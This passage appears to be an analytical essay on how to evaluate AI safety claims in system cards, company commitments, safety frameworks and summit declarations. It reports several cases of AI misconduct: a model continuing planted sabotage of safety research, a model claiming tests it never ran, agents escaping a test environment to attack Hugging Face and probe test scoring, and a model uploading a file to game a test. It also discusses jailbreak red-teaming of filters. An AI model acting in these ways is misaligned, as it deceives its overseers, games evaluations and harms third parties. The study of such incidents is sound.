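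Support for the first part varied widely. OpenAI and especially Anthropic described their filters and gave decent evidence that the filters were hard to defeat. Google said almost nothing about its own. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" but did not describe them, and its model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

The second part was weaker at every company. Anthropic said it could protect its weights from organised criminals, but its security standard did not cover the risk from employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Its claim therefore depends on the assumption that criminals could not bribe one of those employees or take over their computer. xAI claimed protection against "a motivated non-state actor" and gave no reasons.

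### When the tests run out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives much more of the reasoning. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, is for vetted partners.

One of the card's main claims is that Mythos 5 does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses it if it can do the work of the few specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls its conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than it was for earlier models, and publishes the evidence against it.

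In a plant biology exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

These results are less conclusive than they look. If all the teams were equally good, non-specialists would still take the top two places one time in five. All six teams had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it, and the graders only estimated the time saved. But the exercise came closer than any other to measuring what CB-2 describes, and its results were some evidence that the model met the threshold.

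But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas, favoured overcomplicated designs and sometimes carried out plans in which it had already noticed flaws. The reasoning is that world-class experts contribute originality and judgement, so a model that lacks both cannot replace them. Anthropic also discounts the good results because models tend to do worse in real work than in tests. It knows this effect best from software engineering and believes it also occurs in biology, so the support for this point comes mostly from another field.

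A reader can follow this argument and disagree with it, which was hardly possible with the biology sections of 2025. As with Claude 4, though, the company gives no rule for combining the results of its automated tests. Mythos 5 exceeded the "notable capability" level on some tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, where it scored 0.56 and experts scored 0.221, and fell below it on others.

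The claim about AI research depends even more on judgement. Under its policy, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether AI has dramatically sped up progress, which it interprets as a sustained doubling of the pace. It used to rely partly on automated tests of research tasks. Anthropic still publishes the results, but says they are no longer "loadbearing" because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the tests.

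The most important evidence that Mythos 5 cannot replace Anthropic's researchers is now their own experience with it. Staff used the model extensively before its release, and the company says it "does not seem close" to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic supports this with five failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In one, Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error. In another, it claimed to have tested a program "end-to-end" without ever running it, and the program failed as soon as the user tried it. The most common type of fault was stating a guess as fact, with 41 cases.

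The examples are concrete, and most readers would agree that a careful engineer should not do these things, though careful engineers sometimes do. Without a count of human mistakes on the same work, readers can't tell whether 41 in 886 is a high rate or a low one. The warrant, that a model with such faults cannot replace researchers, is also weaker than it seems, because a company might replace researchers with a faster model that makes more mistakes and have a few supervisors catch them.

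Anthropic judges the pace of progress partly by an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Both are above the earlier trend by a similar amount, which the company interprets as a single jump rather than continuing acceleration. The margin of error for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so its true score could be below its predecessor's or well above it. Anthropic also cites unpublished internal measures that show no sustained doubling. METR tested the model too, and Anthropic says the findings were consistent with this conclusion.

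Relying on staff judgement can be reasonable. Researchers who use a model every day see it handle long, messy tasks that no benchmark covers, and a developer that kept citing a saturated test would be giving worse evidence. But employees have a stake in the release, and outsiders can't repeat their experience. Before releasing each new model, Anthropic could ask a large group of staff which parts of their work it could take over, then publish the spread of answers. This would make the judgement easier to check.

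### A sevenfold rise under a calm headline

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is an outside reading of the same document. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not assess the models themselves.

Its first complaint is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the best benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's private testing software or its own evaluation methods, others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that customers can't use. Outsiders therefore have to take those grounds on trust before considering the warrant. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and it credits Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors'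 and about *contamination*, where a model has seen test questions during training.

In its most serious finding, Simula says that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Readers can check both claims against the card.

The institute's testers gave each model the record of a research session in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, written as if the model itself had done it. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When the testers let Mythos 5 start the research from scratch, it never sabotaged anything.

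The figure of seven is right for the comparison with Mythos Preview, though because of rounding the true ratio could be anywhere from about five to ten. For the two Opus models, the figure would be about 14. But Simula's summary leaves out the planted record, so a reader would probably imagine a model that starts sabotaging research unprompted. The institute itself was unsure what the result implies for real use. It called the increase "noteworthy" and warned that a model might drift into misbehaviour during a task and then persist.

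Simula's point about the headline is better supported. Anthropic opens its key findings by calling Mythos 5 "overall comparable to Opus 4.8" on broad measures of safety. Further down the list, it describes the model as "somewhat more vulnerable" to planted text. It adds that the institute saw this too, but that the vulnerability is neither "fully novel" nor "actively dangerous". The figures of 14%, 2% and 1% come about 30 pages later. "Somewhat" is a weak word for a rate that the institute called "significantly higher". The executive summary, which is all that many people will read, does not mention the result.

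But the company also quoted the institute's conclusions at length, including the warning that all the models could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked. Simula, or anyone else, could therefore notice the difference in tone.

Two of Simula's other criticisms need checking. It says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This is true only for some comparisons. In the card, Mythos 5 scores between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on attacks during coding and computer use, but has the best result so far on an outside benchmark. Simula also describes a safeguard that weakened the model on advanced tasks without notifying users. This is apparently the first version of a restriction on using Fable 5 to build competing AI models. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic amended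 it to describe a version that hands such requests to another model and, in Anthropic's apps, notifies the user.

The 2026 card also partly answers the question nostalgebraist asked in 2025. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested, then checked whether it behaved worse. They found no dramatic change and concluded that the awareness was probably not hiding extreme misbehaviour in the kinds of situation they had tested. This result is backing for the missing warrant, but only to the extent that the researchers managed to suppress the awareness.

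### An audit that readers can use

For readers who want a fixed procedure, Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, offers a list of eight questions to ask about a single claim. Each category has a weight, and the reader rates the document from 0 (absent or purely rhetorical) to 4 (explicit, supported and open to challenge). The score is

score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

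with a maximum of 100. A category that is truly outside the claim's scope drops out of the total. Information that the developer left out earns little or nothing, but redacted information can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why.

The table applies the audit to the claim that Mythos 5 has not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The ratings are illustrative.

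| Category and weight | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scope (10) | Which model, version and use does the claim cover? | 3: names the model, but the examples come from a nearly final version |
| Threat (12) | Who could cause what harm, and how? | 2: names large harms, with little on how they would happen |
| Evidence of capability (14) | How did the developer test, and how hard did it try? | 2: describes everyday use, without a human comparison |
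| Threshold (12) | What level counts, and what follows from reaching it? | 3: gives numbers for replacement and for acceleration |
| Safeguards and remaining risk (18) | What reduces the danger, and what is left? | Not relevant: the claim is that the model lacks the ability |
| Governance (12) | Who decided, and who can challenge the decision? | 3: a named officer decides, and METR ran outside tests |
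| Transparency (10) | What is withheld or unknown? | 3: admits that some measures are unpublished and some tests exhausted |
| Monitoring and revision (12) | What would lead to a new assessment? | 3: a significantly more capable model |

The seven ratings add up to 55 of a possible 82 points, or 67%. A stricter reader might argue that Anthropic should discuss safeguards in case its judgement is wrong, and rate that category 0. That one debatable choice would lower the score by 12 percentage points, to 55%.

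Samadi also asks for a separate label for confidence in the evidence, so that readers don't mistake a well-organised document for a well-supported one. Confidence is high if the methods are public and outsiders have challenged or repeated the work, medium if readers can inspect the methods but key evidence stays inside the company, and low if the claim depends mainly on redacted or unspecified evidence. For this claim it would be medium at best, because the argument depends so heavily on the staff's experience and the internal measures.

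In Samadi's own example, OpenAI's promise to publish test results for its major releases scores 61 with medium confidence. He concludes that the promise shows a disclosure policy but cannot show that any particular model's safeguards work. Comparing that 61 with the 67 for Mythos 5 would make little sense, because the first score is for a promise and the second is for a judgement about a model.

Samadi published the audit on his own website as part of a professional portfolio. He reports no trial with a second rater, so nobody knows how closely two readers would agree. He calls the weights approximate and warns that companies could game the audit like any other checklist. The audit is more useful as a list of questions than as a source of scores. It prompts readers to check whether each part connects to the next, for instance whether a developer's tests measure the threat it describes.

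To answer the question about revision, a reader may also need to check later documents. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone who relied on an assessment from June should then have reviewed it.

### Evidence that has to stay secret

Developers can reply that they must not publish their best evidence because it would help attackers, misbehaving models or competitors. This is often true, and a document that met every request for evidence might itself be dangerous.

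However, developers usually need to keep only the grounds (the evidence) secret, and seldom the warrant (the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim). A developer can withhold every question in a biology test and still explain why a model that beats experts on it would not help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI's argument about o3 lacked that explanation, which would have revealed nothing secret. In some cases the reasoning also needs protection, because a model that learned the exact score at which its developer would restrict it might deliberately score just below it. A developer worried about this could register the score privately with an outsider, as STREAM allows.

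Samadi suggests that a developer who withholds details should still name the kind of claim, the threshold, the type of test, the class of safeguard, who decided, how much risk remains and the reason for each redaction. Parts of some documents fall short of this. The contents page of one Anthropic risk report lists an item only as "[Appendix redacted]", which doesn't reveal its subject. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI mentions a campaign with "12 independent PhD experts" but doesn't name them. OpenAI gave no reason for this, though Khuu and colleagues accept that there may be good ones. They also cite the carmaker that programmed its vehicles to cheat in emissions tests as an example of what can happen when outsiders can't inspect how a product passes.

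A reviewer can sometimes examine secret material on the public's behalf. In an unusual version of this, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked it whether the draft section on Mythos 5's behaviour was fair. Its review judged the section fair, and Anthropic published the review with a warning that its tone was a little warmer than the evidence merited. This is weak assurance because Anthropic built the reviewer, chose what it could read and wrote its instructions. The UK institute's findings deserve more weight because its staff are independent of Anthropic, chose their own tests and reported results that the company would have preferred not to have.

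## Comparing company documents with company conduct

A company can write a precise, well-argued safety document and then ignore it. To find out whether it did, a reader has to compare the document with what the company did afterwards. This is hard because most of what outsiders know about a company's conduct also comes from the company.

### When conduct can test a promise

A promise is informative if it helps readers predict what the company will do. Suppose ten developers promise to publish a model report on release day, and nine of them do. If eight of ten developers that made no promise also publish that day, the promise raises a reader's estimate only from 80% to 90%. The promise is much more informative if only two of the others publish, because it then raises the estimate from 20% to 90%.

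A reader also has to know what would break the promise. The developer of Corvid-2, the invented model, pledges to withdraw it if rewording defeats its safeguards in more than 5% of attempts, so failing to withdraw it after such a result would break the pledge. But like many safety commitments, this one is conditional. If the rate never exceeds 5%, the developer hasn't broken its promise, but nobody has learned whether it would withdraw the model. The developer also runs the test that determines whether the promise applies.

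### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that these 16 companies had done what they promised.

The companies had agreed to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They had also agreed to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

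The White House described the commitments in three pages and seldom explained what a company had to do to meet them. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and wrote criteria for each. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To earn the point for this, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

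Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores, using only information the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. If each researcher awarded points about as often as the final scores did, chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

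OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The average was 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. That is surprising, because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand AI.

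Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no models for generating sound or images got full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to explain how. The scoring can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps without subtracting anything for conduct that worked against them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

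The study also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. This was fair to the companies, which could control their scores by publishing more. But it means the study mostly compares the companies' promises with their later descriptions of themselves.

Some of the scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since agreed to let the government test their models, so they would probably earn the point for sharing information with it. OpenAI had no point for detecting threats from its own staff, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions "Insider-Risk programs". The law has also changed. The White House could not penalise a company for breaking its commitments, but California can now fine a large developer that departs from its own safety framework.

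In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's high score would not have helped anyone predict this, because none of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain its models during a test.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The group argued that OpenAI had probably broken the law, since SB 53 obliges the company to follow its framework. OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

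The missing safeguards were those against *misalignment*, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The two sides disagreed about whether a model needs these safeguards whenever it is High in cybersecurity, or only if it also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains passages that support each reading.

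| Part of the framework | Wording | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's, because it does not mention autonomy |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could escape OpenAI's controls | OpenAI's, because the safeguards are meant to match the risks |
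| Responses to long-range autonomy | If the model is also High in any category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | OpenAI's, because for cybersecurity this rule would otherwise add little |
| Arguments that safeguards are sufficient | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | The Midas Project's, because OpenAI could make this argument in a safeguards report instead of skipping the report |

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. A reader would look for OpenAI's duty in the list of safeguards. OpenAI included one condition there, large-scale internal use, and could easily have added a second. But OpenAI's reading is possible, since OpenAI called the list "risk-specific" and described the relevant risk as one that arises together with autonomy.

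In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and explained what it had meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, said that High cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that the role of autonomy was unclear. Its author had no stake in the later dispute, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse the release. But OpenAI could have learned of the problem from this public post and fixed it long before GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

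The post also criticises the requirement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Safeguards that did so would be enough for any model, however dangerous, but only because "sufficiently" already means "enough". Even if both sides had agreed that the safeguards were required, they might still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had provided them.

OpenAI's defence also depended on the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in tests of autonomous work. The system card contains some evidence for this view, because it reports that the American government's testing centre saw the model continue to make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. That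 doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's definition also requires the model to be able to complete something like a serious cyberattack without human direction.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution. It also could not reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the misalignment safeguards. It did monitor its staff's use of the model, but acknowledged that this monitoring happened after the fact and could not prevent harm.

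California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and appears to have taken no public action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argues that the act's maximum fine does little to deter a company then worth $730 billion. Gallagher also points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

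Whoever was right about the law, even a careful reader of the framework in January 2026 could not have predicted whether OpenAI would apply the misalignment safeguards to its next model.

### A kept promise and a late report

OpenAI kept a clearer promise with the same release. In its framework, the company promises to publish information about its tests, its reasons for a major release, and the safeguards on any model above the High threshold. Anyone can check whether it has published this information. OpenAI published the system card when it launched the model, and the card covers all three.

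Some of the published results are unflattering, and a company that cared only about appearances would have been less likely to publish them. Testers who spent 3,526 hours attacking one of OpenAI's filters found six methods that each defeated it on all six sample requests, and another 132 cases where it failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a method that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests within 200 tries.

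However, OpenAI may have published the card for reasons other than its promise. California had required a report by release day since 1 January, and OpenAI had been publishing system cards for years before that. The failure rates are better evidence of openness than the card's existence, because the law lets developers decide how much detail to include.

That same month, Google may have published a report a week late. On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further tests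 by Google had confirmed the model was safe.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had used the model for seven days without a report on it. This is plausible but not certain, because Deep Think gives a model more time to reason, which could explain some of the jump in the score. If Google did the further tests, it may have kept its framework's promise, which was to evaluate the model. But anyone who relied on the older report that week may have been reading about the wrong model.

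### Outside accounts of the Hugging Face incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and said they had been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own. The outside investigators confirmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and gave readers a much better idea of the scale. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This is consistent with OpenAI's first account, which mentioned "two models", because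 many agents can run on the same model, but few readers of that account would have imagined hundreds of agents working together.

METR disagreed with the first account about the purpose of the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This could affect how a developer tries to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents from trying to work out the scoring.

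After the incident, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's framework were, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. In February OpenAI had argued that these safeguards were due only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. It had since rated GPT-5.6 as High, and the agents had reportedly worked without human direction for days, so the safeguards were probably due even on OpenAI's own reading.

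Several experts went further and argued that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought that a plain reading supported the experts, but that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the agents had done that. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time and referred to its coming report.

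In August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These measures are expensive, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement. But pausing one training run is less than halting development. OpenAI also took these steps after a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done if nobody had found out.

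Courts may eventually learn more than the outside investigators did, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that readers of its public documents never see. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, and the company told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The allegations are unproven. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes the grounds as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Those grounds do not depend on SB 53, so the case may not settle what that act requires of a company with an ambiguous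 framework.

### Where the comparison can mislead

A company may do what it promised for reasons other than the promise. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to tell customers anyway. The companies that signed first also scored higher on average, but Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' practices were already closer to the commitments. The study did not include companies that never signed, so it cannot show how much difference signing made.

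Motives are just as hard to infer when a company changes its position, because different motives can lead to the same public statement. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. The Midas Project could build its case about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had discussed the missing safeguards in its own system card. If OpenAI had omitted that passage, it might have avoided the dispute. Counting known breaches can therefore make an open company look worse than a secretive one. The White House study had the opposite bias because it gave points for published evidence.

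Some conduct stays private for a long time. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents involving its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source in a test. Anyone who judged OpenAI's conduct in the meantime didn't know about it. OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing such incidents on the same day, so future delays may be shorter, but its own senior staff will decide which incidents to investigate further.

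The most serious problem is that vague promises are the hardest to break. xAI's former limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test was unusually clear. A week after publishing it in August 2025, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, because they act more independently. xAI looks worse than a company that promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", even though that company might have released the same model without anyone noticing a problem.

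Firm promises can also distort a company's judgement about whether those promises apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company under that pressure could keep every promise by always finding its models just below the threshold.

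It helps to count the promises that a company could have broken. Suppose the developer of Corvid-2 makes 20 commitments. Twelve are too vague for anyone to identify a breach, and five others depend on events that have not happened. The developer keeps two of the remaining three and breaks one. A reader should give much more weight to one breach in three tested commitments than to one in 20, the figure the developer could boast about, although three cases are too few for a reliable rate.

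## Government statements, registers and test reports

Governments ask companies for clear documents about AI, but their own can be just as vague. The most general are the declarations they negotiate at AI summits. A reader can test a declaration by picking one sentence and asking what it requires a signatory to do differently.

### Four summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This statement doesn't require anyone to do anything differently, and it fails the reversal test because no government would call for irresponsible AI.

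Another paragraph of the declaration has more content. It assigns "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of unusually powerful models, while companies often present safety as a duty they share with users and governments. But the signatories only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and only to a "context-appropriate" degree.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, which requires nothing of them. Companies at the same summit made a much more definite promise to publish safety frameworks.

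The Paris declaration of February 2025 gave priority to safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI. Its 61 signatories included China, India, France and Germany, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign, although hardly anyone favours unsafe or unethical AI. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He was describing American policy in general, so his speech is only indirect evidence of why his government refused.

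Britain wanted a more definite text, while the Americans seemed to dislike the direction of the text even though it was vague. A reader who applied the reversal test only to the wording would have missed this disagreement, so it helps to check who didn't sign a declaration as well as what it says.

Participants at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi declared that today's choices will shape the world that future generations inherit (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). This time the United States and Britain joined the declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) puts the number of endorsements at 88, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) later gave the total as 89 countries and the EU.

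CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) points out that the New Delhi principles are voluntary, so they do not obviously answer Britain's complaint about clarity. According to The Week, earlier summits focused on the risks of the most advanced models, while India focused on economic and social development. Governments may find it easier to agree about sharing benefits than about controlling dangers.

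### What diplomats gain from vague texts

A diplomat might reply that a declaration is meant to record what governments already agree on, not to work like a contract, and that officials can cite it when they propose the next step. The UK government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, described the declaration in these terms in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), calling it a landmark because it recognised a shared view of AI's risks and a need to act together.

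There is some evidence for this defence. The day after the general declaration, a smaller group discussed the narrower subject of testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies or laboratories. China, which had signed the declaration, isn't on the list. Bletchley also led to lasting work, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the report's mandate to the summit.

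But a vague declaration can also replace the next step, because a government can point to its signature when asked what it has done. Later declarations should help to show whether this is happening. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsements roughly tripled, but the declarations didn't become noticeably more demanding about safety.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is legally voluntary, though Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

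The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord, which begins with the belief that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". This takes a side in a dispute, even though it sounds like a truism, because it gives companies the main responsibility when others wanted the government to take more of it.

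The companies then promise to monitor their models with "robust internal controls", empower an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee everything. "Robust" commits a company to very little. The last two promises are firmer because a company without an outside auditor or evaluator must find one, and a company without such a committee must set one up, which goes beyond the 2023 company commitments.

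None of the four clauses sets a deadline or requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If the developer of an invented model, Corvid-2, designed a filter to stop half of all requests for malicious software and it stopped 52%, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was operating as intended.

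The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single break-in like the one at Hugging Face that July would be hard to reconcile with this promise, although a company might argue about what "unintended" covers.

The signatories left open whether the accord's steps should become law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Basu, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The sentence about future laws fits both views. The best early evidence will be whether each of the six companies names its auditor and its board committee.

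### Did agencies do what the law required?

Laws are easier to check than declarations because they usually specify who must do what. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, studied two presidential orders and an act of Congress on AI. They listed every requirement in these texts, such as that an agency "shall publish" something, and counted 45. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. Where a duty was unclear, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

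They confirmed that agencies had met 27% of the requirements and had missed 16%. They could not settle the other 58%. (The paper's text puts the first group at 11 requirements, but the percentages fit only 12. The headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" in its summary table also seem to have changed places.)

Lawrence and colleagues' abstract gives the result as "fewer than 40 percent", and later work, including *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), repeats that phrase. It is accurate, but most readers would probably imagine a figure closer to 40 than to 27. The 58%, however, may include duties that agencies carried out but did not announce. The study is therefore better evidence that the public could not check compliance than that agencies had ignored the law.

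Deadlines helped only in part. Agencies more often met duties under the two orders when those duties had a date and a specific product, but they met none of the four duties with deadlines under the act. Some of the work agencies completed was about 16 months late.

One of the orders required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans explaining how they could regulate AI, but it did not list the agencies. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee which ones it covered, got no answer, and settled on 41 themselves. Only five had published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of the form. The Department of Health and Human Services used the same form to list 11 relevant laws, more than 32 collections of information about AI and four planned regulations. These two documents would be equal in a count of published plans.

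The other order required agencies to publish an inventory of how they used AI. The share that had not published one depended on which agencies the researchers counted.

| Agencies counted | Number | No published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 220 | 76% |
| Parent agencies only | 78 | 78% |
| Agencies and sub-agencies with more than 400 staff | 125 | 62% |
| Parent agencies with more than 400 staff | 37 | 57% |

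Even on the count most favourable to the government, 47% of the agencies had published no inventory. Some of them may have had no AI to list, and the order did not make clear whether such agencies had to say so, so outsiders could not tell them from agencies that had ignored the order. Some of the published inventories were also unreliable. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no uses of AI, although an earlier official study had found some.

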